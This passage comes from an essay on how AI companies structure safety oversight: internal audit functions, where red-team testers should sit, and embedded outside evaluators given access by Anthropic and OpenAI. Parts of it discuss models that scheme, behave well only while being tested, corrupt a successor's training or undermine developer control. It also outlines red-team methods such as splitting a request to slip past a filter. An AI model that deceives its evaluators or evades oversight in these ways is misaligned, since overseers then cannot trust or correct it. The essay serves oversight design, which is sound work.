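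The regulators have since loosened the rules. On 17 April 2026 they replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's handbook on the subject the same day. The new guidance still calls for effective challenge, and the people who do it still need "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". But the quality of validation now depends on how rigorous the review is "rather than on organizational structure". A bank with an urgent business need can use a model before anyone has validated it, as long as it attends to the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on use. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing to cover.

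After 15 years' experience, bank regulators put less weight on structure than they used to, which complicates the use of banking as proof that AI companies need separate checkers. The regulators were also responding to feedback from the industry, which has its own reasons to prefer lighter rules, so the change is only modest evidence that separation matters less than people thought.

The older rules may fit AI badly. GARP (2026), an association of risk professionals, notes that SR 11-7 assumed a fairly clear separation between developing, validating and using a model, and that firms are reassessing who should validate AI systems built into their products. People who validate mortgage models can also compare forecasts with real defaults every month, whereas nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes against which to check a developer's risk estimate.

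### What to audit

Schuett left open how a company should set up the function. Gomez and colleagues took up that question in December 2025, partly with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in mind. Companies that sign the code must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage severe risks, and the results must go to the board or its equivalent. The code does not specify whether internal auditors should do the assessment.

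Gomez and colleagues compare three things auditors could examine. The first is the model itself, for example whether a filter blocks dangerous answers under attack. The second is the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would want to copy). The third is governance, including who decides on a release and what information they have.

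| What auditors examine | Cost | Friction | How fast findings go stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | High | High | Quickly |
| Surrounding systems | Medium | Medium | Moderately |
| Governance | Low | Low | Slowly |
| All three | High | Medium | Slowly |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but most are easy to believe. An audit of a model needs scarce specialists and may hold up a release, and a new method of attack can make its conclusions worthless within weeks. An audit of governance mostly involves reading minutes and interviewing people, and committees change slowly. The last row is more doubtful. Gomez and colleagues reason that auditors who look at all three levels can detect or compensate for a weakness in any one of them, but a sound committee structure doesn't make up for an outdated test of a filter.

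An audit that reviews only paperwork is the cheapest kind and the most likely to give false comfort. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures, but staff had not fixed known software weaknesses, which attackers then exploited. An auditor who read only the documents might have given Equifax good marks. Boeing also had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits of actual practice found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

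Schuett sees some public relations value in being the first developer with an internal audit function. He adds in a footnote that being seen to be audited may matter more to a company's legitimacy than the audit's substance. A board can guard against this by asking, for each conclusion, whether auditors tested a control or only read its description.

### Who should do it, and how often

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the auditing, or keep a chief auditor on staff who brings in specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement. Employees know how the company works in practice, and sensitive material can stay inside it, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs the widest access to secrets and may also sell the company consulting services. The mixed arrangement takes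 more coordination, and staff and specialists may be unsure who is responsible for a finding.

Hiring outside specialists when needed is also the best answer to the shortage of expertise, because few people can both audit a release process and judge a chemistry experiment. A chief auditor who understands evidence can hire a chemist for a month. She could also borrow chemists from the company's own safety team, but they should not review controls they recently helped design. The arrangement can change as the company grows. Monzo, a British bank founded as a start-up, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders, and by 2024 did most of it itself.

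Other industries usually audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. But Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days, so a company that audited its model tests once a year would release about three more models before the auditors returned. Repeating a full audit every quarter would solve this, but it would take up the time of the safety staff whose work the audit is supposed to improve.

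They suggest auditing different subjects at different intervals. Auditors could review governance once a year. After an incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities, they could complete a rapid review in six to eight weeks, which would give the board a narrower conclusion much sooner. Software could check some controls continuously, such as whether the company is logging what its agents do, but somebody would then have to audit the software.

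Revising the plan is much less work than repeating an audit, since it mainly takes the chief auditor's time. Gomez and colleagues recommend revisiting it at least every few months, and they give an example from Anthropic. In August 2025 the company reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, so an audit plan approved that summer would have been out of date by the winter.

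### What auditors need to see

Internal auditors can in principle see everything, which worries security staff at a company whose most valuable possession, its model weights, fits on a few disks. Gomez and colleagues reply that different audits need different information. To plan their work and audit governance, auditors need organisation charts and board minutes, which would do little damage if they leaked. Planning also draws on more sensitive material, such as internal procedures and records of past incidents. To check whether staff follow a procedure, auditors need to interview them and compare what they did with what the documents require. Technical material, such as logs, test results and sometimes the weights, matters most for audits of models and systems.

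For the most sensitive material, a company can set up a clean room, a computer environment that records everything auditors do and prevents them from copying anything out. It can also limit how long they have access and how many queries they make. OpenAI allowed Apollo Research to read the private reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, under limits like these.

These precautions reduce the risk of a leak, but they can also limit what an auditor finds. Auditors distinguish "reasonable" assurance, based on enough evidence to support a firm conclusion, from "limited" assurance, which rests on less. If the company withholds its logs, auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance, so that directors are less likely to take false comfort from the report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's written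 answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the most sensitive evidence. It also identified where the evidence was strong and where it was limited.

### A year's audit plan

Suppose a developer with one leading model has just appointed a chief auditor, who begins with a list of risks scored by likelihood and impact. In a sample list by Gomez and colleagues, three risks share the top score of 15: help with making weapons, catastrophic cyberattacks, and theft of the model's weights by a foreign state. The risk that tests miss a dangerous ability scores 10, and the risk that staff misuse an unreleased model scores 8.

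She then works out how each risk could turn into harm. For somebody to poison people with the model's help, staff would have to miss the ability in testing, or see it and release the model anyway. The filter would have to let the questions through, and the people monitoring conversations would have to notice too late. Her team could audit each of these steps but can't cover all of them in a year, so she proposes a selection and the board approves it.

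| When | Subject | Days | What the auditors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Tests for dangerous chemistry | 100 | Did staff test the same version that the company released? |
| April to June | Filters | 100 | Do they hold when an attacker splits up a request? |
| July to September | Response to incidents | 80 | Can staff trace misuse and stop it? |
| October to December | Release decisions | 60 | Did any model go out over an unresolved objection? |
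| Any time | Reserve | 60 | A rapid review after a surprise |

The first three allotments of time come from Gomez and colleagues, whose sample plan deals with cyberattacks. The last two are invented. The total is 400 days, enough work for two full-time auditors if each spends 200 days a year on audits. OpenAI offers $342,000 to $380,000 for its technology audit leader. Its job posting *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader* offers $266,000 to $295,000 for the equivalent post in finance and operations. Paying a chief auditor and two colleagues $380,000 each would cost about $1.1 million a year before equity, benefits and outside specialists.

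The audit plan leaves out the theft of model weights, although that risk has one of the highest scores. The chief auditor tells the board this when she asks it to approve the plan, so the directors know what her team would not check. They can pay for a third auditor, drop something else to make room, or rely for a year on the security certificates the company already gets from outside firms.

In February her team reviews the last six releases. For each one, the auditors compare a digital fingerprint of the model that staff tested with a fingerprint of the model that customers received. Four pairs match. In the other two cases, developers trained the model a little more after the tests, and nobody repeated the tests. The developers say in interviews that the changes were trivial. An outside chemist reruns the tests in a clean room and finds that one of the two released models is noticeably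 more useful to a poisoner than the version the company tested.

The auditors recommend that no model be released unless the fingerprints match. The head of product agrees for major releases but refuses for small updates, because retesting would add two days to each. The chief auditor thinks he is wrong, since both mismatches were in small updates. She can't overrule him, so she takes the disagreement to the board's audit committee in April.

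Her two-page report begins with her conclusion that the company's safety tests do not reliably cover the models it sells. It then gives the evidence, the head of product's objection in words he has approved, and the manager responsible and the deadline for each repair. It also lists what her team could not see. The committee sides with her on updates that involve further training and with the head of product on the rest. In July her auditors go back to check that the new rule is in force.

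In the third quarter, the auditors discover that the company deletes conversation records too soon for investigators to work out how a misuse incident happened. Gomez and colleagues use this as their sample finding and recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, for example 90 days. A red team would have little reason to discover this problem, because attacking a model doesn't reveal gaps in record-keeping.

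This plan would not have directly helped the tester who found a recipe a week before launch, since no auditor was due to look at that release until months later. It might have helped her indirectly, because in the last quarter the auditors trace what happened to every serious finding of the year. A head of product who knows this has a reason not to bury a finding in a list of known issues, but only if he expects the board to care.

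### Boards that do not act

The committee in this example read the report and made a decision, but another board could note the auditor's findings and take no action. The IIA's standards do not require directors to follow her advice, and she cannot stop a release herself.

The head of the function can make the board's inaction harder to hide. If directors choose to accept a risk, she can ask them to record the decision and their reason in the minutes, so they can't later say that nobody told them. Gomez and colleagues also suggest two checks that would expose a passive board. Auditors can look for a release that went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern recorded in the minutes, and for any documented case in which the safety framework stopped or changed a decision. If a company has made 20 releases under its framework and can't produce such a case, either all its models were safe or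 the framework has had no effect.

However, the chief auditor would then be assessing the directors who approve her budget and can remove her. Separation from management protects her from the head of product and the chief executive, but not from the board. Schuett does not think society should rely on companies to adopt internal audit voluntarily, and expects regulation will eventually be necessary.

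## The case for testers who belong to the development and safety teams

People who want testers inside the development and safety teams point out that auditors often arrive after a launch and don't repair the faults they find. They also think that failures cost less to fix early, and that engineers listen more readily to a colleague than to a stranger.

If the tester who found the toxic-agent recipe had belonged to the team that trained the model, she would have had an early version two months before launch. She would also have known that the team taught the model to refuse dangerous requests using examples that each contained a single question, so she might have tried splitting a request into five on her first day. An engineer on the team could then have added longer conversations to the next round of training. A tester who gets the model a week before launch can only ask for a filter, because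 there is no time to retrain the model.

Late testing seems to be common. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who attack generative AI systems or work closely with those who do. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. One tester's group found that it could pause the sensors feeding a weather-prediction system. The fault lay in the system's basic design, the defenders could not repair it, and the bosses ordered the attacks to stop. Ren and colleagues conclude that red teaming should happen throughout development, while the design can still change. Their sample is small, with an average age of 26, and more than half had under a year's experience, so it is weak evidence about the largest AI developers.

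### Specialists and responsibility

Another argument for embedding testers in these teams is expertise. A biologist who works every day with the people building biological safeguards will probably know more about those safeguards than one who visits from a central team. The case is stronger for AI self-improvement, since AI researchers are best able to tell whether a model speeds up AI research.

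When Microsoft's testers automated part of their work, they found that a language model could judge whether an answer contained hate speech but was less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, so they brought in experts (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). Knowing the subject isn't always enough, though. One of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed worked on a therapy chatbot and had invited psychologists to help. The psychologists didn't know how generative AI works, and their standard questionnaires confused or annoyed users when a chatbot asked the questions. An expert who works alongside the developers has a chance to learn how the technology works.

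A central team can also lead everyone else to stop watching for risks. The technology news site TNW made this argument in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), warning that a central function can become "the place where warnings go to be filed rather ...". OpenAI defends the reorganisation by pointing to its "strong research leaders" in each subject. Warnings can go unheeded when developers assume that the safety team will catch any problem, and the safety team assumes that developers will fix whatever it reports. In computer security, *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of people who handle security flaws at work and found a similar difficulty: uncertainty about who is responsible was among the most persistent problems.

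If safety work is spread across teams and everyone is responsible for it, as Elon Musk reportedly said of xAI, there may still be nobody accountable for a particular failure. Each team would need a named person who has to answer for its failures.

Specialists in separate teams may also miss failures that involve more than one specialty. In one operation, Microsoft's testers used prompts in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions, tricked the model into writing a script that ran them, and used the script to extract private data. A language specialist and a security specialist working separately could each have seen only a minor weakness.

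### Review by peers and approval by outsiders

The best-known numbers on this question come from ordinary software. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), led by Nicole Forsgren at Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or closely with software delivery. It sorted them into four groups based on how often they reported that their organisation released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how often changes caused a failure, and how long recovery took. A typical respondent in the lowest group, about 12 per cent of the sample, said that 46 to 60 per cent of changes caused a failure, compared with at most 15 per cent in the top group.

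Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group if significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. The researchers found no evidence that such approval prevented failures, which is its purpose. Extra approvals were associated with slower, larger and less frequent releases, which are riskier. The researchers recommend that another member of the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch what the reviewer misses. That way, nobody approves their own work, and the reviewer understands the change. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* adds that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications.

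In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim had more bluntly called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*). The book draws on the same research programme, so it isn't independent confirmation. Forrester's *The New Change Management*, which is closer to independent confirmation, likewise found no link between sending every change to a board and fewer failures. But it found a strong link between effective change management and systems that stay up, so the findings don't suggest that companies should stop reviewing changes.

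The 2019 survey can't show that approval boards cause poor performance. It measured correlations at a single point in time, among people recruited through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts. DORA itself points out that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so poor performance may have led some of them to set up boards.

A bigger difficulty in applying the result to AI is that peer review might be the best way to prevent frequent, visible failures and still be a poor way to prevent rare, hidden ones. In the survey, a failed change is one that degrades a service, such as an update that takes a website down. Somebody notices and reverses it, often within the hour. A model that helps a poisoner causes no outage, and the company may never hear about it. If the company has published the model's weights, it also can't take them back.

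The findings also don't count against every proposal for separation. Schuett's auditors don't approve changes, so they would not cause the delays that DORA measured. A safety board that had to sign off every small update would be much closer to what DORA warns against. But DORA would still leave senior boards a say in decisions that trade speed to market against business risk, as many decisions to release a frontier model do.

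### What makes developers act

Developers may find it easier to understand a tester who sits near them, but it's less clear that they will do what she asks. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight US technology companies, including on red teaming, internal audits and measuring harm. These staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it, since measurement doesn't compete with anything the product team wants.

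At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, one scientist joined a major project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." At another company, staff added a fairness measure to the system used to compare versions of a product. Developers could then see the number every time they tested a change, but getting them to act on it was still difficult.

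Product teams were most likely to act when a law required the change, when the problem made the product worse for customers, or when a public scandal had already begun. The interviewees learned to present their concerns in those terms. A product manager said there was virtually no way to get fairness work done if there was no legal risk and the work seriously hurt the product.

This gives an embedded tester an advantage, because she knows the team's schedule and can describe a failure as a defect in something her colleagues are proud of. But many ethics teams in the study sat inside product or engineering divisions and still lacked authority. They got information by being close to product teams, and some built friendly relations with those teams mainly to find out what was coming. Their leverage in negotiations came from a release procedure backed by senior leaders. Ahlawat and colleagues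 recommend going further by writing shared goals into the product team's official targets and giving ethics teams their own engineers.

Relying on good relations is also risky for the tester. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that ethics workers lacked formal support and so had to depend on personal influence, often at high personal risk. An embedded tester would be in the same position if she could rely only on the goodwill of the people she criticises.

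All three interview studies give one side of these disputes, which product managers might describe differently. Better evidence is hard to get. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on 22 interviews, explains that companies often do this work in confidential settings where researchers can't watch.

### Microsoft's experience

Microsoft's AI Red Team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, and several of its lessons favour testers who know the system well. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with what a system can do and where people will use it. A small model may not understand instructions written in base64, a way of encoding text, so attacking it that way would waste time. The same model is much more dangerous when summarising patient records than when helping with a short story. Testers on the product team know these things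 from the start, so they don't have to ask as a visiting tester would.

They also favour repeated rounds of attack and repair over a single test. Microsoft used this approach on its Phi-3 language models, and the paper suggests that continuous attack and defence may work even better. In another operation, the red team broke into a video-processing service through an outdated component, which the developers then updated and cut off from the network. More of these rounds fit into a schedule when testers can talk to developers sooner.

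However, the team that learned these lessons is a central one that only identifies risks, while product teams have the resources to fix them. Microsoft's experience therefore suggests that a company can get quick repairs without putting testers on the product team, provided someone on the product team has time set aside for the work. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who are describing their own team's work, don't report how many findings product teams fixed, postponed or ignored, so it is unclear how often quick repairs happen.

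### Attacks that run during training

Red teaming competes for time within release schedules, as *PersonaTeaming* (2026) points out, and companies increasingly share the work among policy analysts, subject experts and product managers as well as AI researchers. Automation could relieve some of this pressure. Microsoft's PyRIT, for example, generates attacks, runs them and scores the answers. Repetition matters because a model may give a safe answer many times before it gives a dangerous one. If an attack works once in 200 attempts on average, a person who tries it 50 times has about a 22 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, while a program that tries it 1,000 times has a better than 99 per cent chance.

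In 2025, 11 of the 15 red teamers whom Ren and colleagues asked had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them. The tools have since improved quickly. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system meant to cut the work from weeks to hours, and by October 2026 Anthropic's automated attacker had met the company's goal of matching its bug bounty participants.

Attacks that are fast and cheap to run make it practical to test a model throughout training. A company might save a copy of the model every night and run the same thousand attacks on it. By morning, the developers would know whether yesterday's change had made the model easier to misuse. The developers are the obvious people to run these tests, because an outside organisation would need nightly access to an unreleased model and somebody to explain what had changed.

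Developers are also the people most likely to make the attack program's results meaningless. If they train the model on every attack that succeeds, the program will eventually stop finding anything, and it will be unclear whether the model has become safer or has only learned to resist that particular program. Someone else therefore has to withhold a separate set of attacks from the developers, as Google DeepMind's assurance group does with its test prompts.

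Automation therefore makes it less important who carries out the attacks and more important who chooses the targets, checks the scoring and decides how many successful attacks are too many. An automated program also leaves a complete record, provided nobody deletes it. An auditor could later read six months of nightly results and see when a problem appeared and what the developers did about it.

### Reviewing their own work

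The main objection to integration is that people who helped build a model are poor judges of it, partly because they are too familiar with it. A red-teaming researcher at a university told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults in the training method, which leads them into the developers' "defense trap". In another case, a manager told testers to avoid any attack already described online because the engineers would have fixed it. That is a reasonable guess about good engineers, but a red team is supposed to check such guesses.

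The embedded tester is also less independent. She shares a deadline with her colleagues, and probably a bonus, and she may like the engineer who wrote the refusal examples. These ties can affect her work even if she hides nothing, because she can stop looking for problems a little earlier than a stranger would.

Supporters of integration can reply that a second person on the same team still catches mistakes. This is true of slips, which the person who made them wants to correct as soon as somebody points them out, but much less true when the whole team wants to launch on Friday. Supporters can also point out that outsiders depend on somebody too. The tester who worked on the weather system was a contractor, and the attacks still ended because the client was angry. Another contractor recalled that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win.

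The objection is most convincing when it concerns judgement. A tester who knows the model well may be the best person to discover that it gives out a recipe, even if she misses some attacks that a stranger would try. But she is a bad choice to decide whether nine successes in ten attempts is acceptable, because any answer but yes would upset her colleagues. A company can let her find the problem and have somebody else decide how serious it is.

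### Embedded testers with a separate manager

A compromise is to seat testers with the developers but have them report to a head of testing outside the team, who hires them, reviews their performance and pays them from a budget that the head of product doesn't control. The testers go to the team's meetings, use its tools and try each version of the model as it appears. They tell the developers about a failure the same day and also record it where the head of testing can see it. If the developers decide not to fix it, the head of testing can escalate the dispute.

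Putting a tester in each team costs more than running a central group. Suppose six teams work on a model and its safeguards. A central group can manage with four testers and a manager because it can concentrate on whichever team is closest to a launch. Putting one tester in each team takes six testers and a manager, plus perhaps two more people to cover absences and keep the secret attacks, which brings the total to nine salaries instead of five. Some testers will also have little to do while their team is between projects.

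The tester gets two sets of instructions. Her manager may want her to spend the week on a new kind of attack while the team wants her to check today's repair. Developers may also be less open with someone who reports elsewhere. One ethics worker told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams had not given testers access to a version that matched what customers used, so the only effective way to test the product was to write programs that collected its answers. The tester's mandate would have to guarantee that access. She would probably also have to change teams every year or so, before she became too used to one team's way of thinking. Each move would lose some of the knowledge that justified putting her there.

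A separate testing budget doesn't pay for repairs. If the head of testing hires engineers to make them, as Ahlawat and colleagues recommend for ethics teams, her group will end up reviewing its own fixes. If she doesn't, repairs will still have to compete with new features for the developers' time. She can at least count how often the company releases a model that failed a test, but she would have to take that figure to the chief executive, who also sets her budget.

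## The case for outside evaluators working inside the company

The company employs both the auditor who reports to the board and the tester who sits with the developers. It can promote or dismiss them, and it decides what they may say in public. Supporters of embedding outside evaluators conclude that no reporting line can make an employee independent enough to vouch for the company to outsiders.

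The most obvious reason to use outside evaluators, though probably not the best one, is that many people at AI companies own shares in them, so a tester who delays a launch loses a little money. But if she owns $1 million of shares and her finding lowers the company's value by one per cent, she loses $10,000, and few safety researchers would keep quiet about a recipe for a toxic agent to save that much. Her managers may own far more, and they decide whether she is promoted. If they dismiss her, she immediately loses her salary and her access to the evidence. An outside evaluator removed by the company still has an employer, and may have a contractual right to tell the public what happened.

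Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives a reason for using outside evaluators that would hold even if every employee were brave and honest. Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If a developer searches its training records thoroughly and announces that it found no scheming, outsiders have little reason to believe it, because the evidence is in records the developer can't publish. An independent evaluator can read those records and publish only the conclusion.

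Developers may also not look very hard for scheming. According to Apollo Research, they study training mainly to fix faults that make a model less capable or less pleasant to use. A model that schemes competently has no such faults, so the product team has no commercial reason to look for scheming. Apollo admits that developers know their own training runs better than outsiders do, but argues that detecting scheming takes different skills, which an evaluator can build once and use at several companies. That works only if several companies let the evaluator in. Apollo also hopes to do this work itself, so it has a business interest in the argument.

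### What a visitor can see

Until the autumn of 2026, companies controlled most of the evidence even in good outside testing. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it had ten business days to run a small number of its own tests. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final version.

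In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI supplied the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, which is more than most outsiders get. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the work (METR 2026). An evaluator in this position can notice inconsistencies in a company's figures but has little chance of noticing a test that the company ran and didn't report. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also finds that outside evaluators lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

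Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough:

- Companies use their models internally long before they release them. A misaligned model could do serious damage in that time, for example by corrupting the training of its successor.
- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and what staff do after an alarm. No amount of questioning the model will reveal this.
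- Models increasingly recognise tests. A deceptive model that knows it is in a test can behave well until the test is over, as Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May.

Apollo gives the example of the attack that OpenAI's autonomous systems carried out in 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so in Apollo's view nobody could have caught it by testing the final version. Apollo proposes giving outside evaluators access equivalent to an employee's.

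That access could grow in steps. Apollo Research's July paper starts with tests on unfinished versions of a model. The developer can run these tests and send the evaluator the answers, but letting the evaluator question each version directly is more useful because the evaluator can follow up on surprising answers. The next step adds the training data and the records of how the model behaved in training. The last step adds a log of what staff noticed and what they changed in response.

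The log matters because a series of sensible decisions can add up to a bad one. If engineers respond to alarming passages in a model's written reasoning by adding training examples with nicer reasoning, and do this often enough, they may change what the model writes without changing how it thinks. Apollo points out that a developer has a clear incentive to play down how often it did this. An internal auditor could read the same log, but she couldn't easily persuade the public or a rival company that she had read it fairly.

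Companies object that such access would expose their most valuable secrets. Apollo divides these secrets into two kinds. Training data is valuable only in bulk, so a company can protect it with a clean room. A clever algorithm may take only two sentences to explain, and once an evaluator knows it, only a non-disclosure agreement protects the company. Financial auditors and chip factories that handle competing customers' designs already operate despite this problem. Apollo is also optimistic that evaluators can avoid delaying a release by working during training.

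The paper is less optimistic that developers will see much commercial benefit. They already have every reason to find the faults that cost them money, and they are better at it than outsiders. Evaluators are most useful for finding the faults that a developer has least reason to look for, which also makes the evaluators hard to justify to a finance department.

### The AI Assurance Levels

*Embedded* describes where evaluators sit and what they can see, but not how far a reader can trust their report. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, tries to grade this. It defines such auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep and secure access to non-public information and would examine the whole organisation, including how it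 uses models internally, protects its secrets and makes decisions about safety. Schuett wants internal auditors to do much of this work, but here the auditors belong to another organisation.

The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), from AAL-1, a time-limited audit, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. A higher level gives readers more confidence in the findings, but it doesn't mean the company is safer, since an AAL-4 audit could still produce a damning report. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for every frontier developer to meet at least AAL-1 and for the most advanced ones to reach AAL-2 soon. According to the paper, researchers still have to develop the technology for the upper levels.

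An invented example shows why each gain in confidence costs more than the last. Suppose a company claims that its filter stops people from getting a recipe for a toxic agent:

1. Auditors read the company's test results and check a sample of them.
2. They rerun the tests themselves, on the version that customers use.
3. They search internal records and interview staff to find out whether anybody dropped an embarrassing test.
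4. They obtain evidence that the company could not have forged, such as a tamper-proof record of which model ran on which machine.

These four steps show the direction in which the paper's levels progress, but they are not its definitions of those levels. The first step takes a few days and some cooperation. The third is hardly possible for a visitor with ten days and a questionnaire, and the fourth may need equipment that nobody has built yet.

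The paper lists three conditions besides better technology. Standards have to be high enough that auditing doesn't become box-ticking. The number of auditors has to grow quickly without a loss of quality, and companies need clearer and stronger incentives to submit to an audit. These conditions conflict, since the fastest way to get more auditors is to accept worse ones.

### The pledges of September 2026

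On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company would embed outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies have since linked their plans to a White House accord on outside evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described a more modest role for outsiders, in which they mainly test models to confirm or add to the evidence for the company's safety claims.

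Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership on 18 September with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will attack models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how embedded evaluators, unlike visiting ones, can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions that govern it and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

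On 15 October Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), six METR staff moved in, and the company cannot veto their conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that they received company hardware, workspace and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological threats, as an evaluator and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face.

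On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the company's monitoring.

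Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has a different role. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements, but it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that reports mainly to the developer is closer to a specialist supplier than to an auditor.

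### What the contracts allow

Three of the arrangements show how much the word "embedded" can cover:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Began in October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, unfinished versions, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
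| Questions | First assessment: how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture bad behaviour |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information |
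| Staff interviews | Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to speak directly to employees | Approved staff; others only after OpenAI is involved | Not among the listed terms |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto over conclusions | Two public reports | One public report, on released models only |
| Conflict rules | No equity in Anthropic and no financial dependence on it | Disclosure of conflicts; cooling-off periods | As for Apollo; OpenAI also screens the staff |

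The developer has a large say in which questions evaluators investigate. At OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's safety claims, and Apollo's four claims follow this design. The design produces a clear answer, but a developer could offer only claims it expects to survive testing.

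Transluce can ask for more access during its six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions. Apollo has a similar right, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". This right doesn't guarantee evaluators access, but it lets them tell the public when access was refused.

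Redaction has already limited what an outside evaluator could publish about Anthropic. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, along with a review of part of an Anthropic Risk Report. METR says in the study that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, and METR could list important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Still, readers mostly can't check METR's reasoning. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is the more independent of the two.

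OpenAI's rules on interviews are stricter. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is sensible because employees may be wrong about projects they don't work on. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

The rule for employees who approach Apollo on their own is harder to defend. If OpenAI hasn't approved them in advance, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who thinks her manager is hiding a problem would therefore reveal herself to OpenAI before she could explain the problem to Apollo. Schuett wanted internal auditors to give staff a safe place to complain, and an outside evaluator bound by this rule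 is a less safe one.

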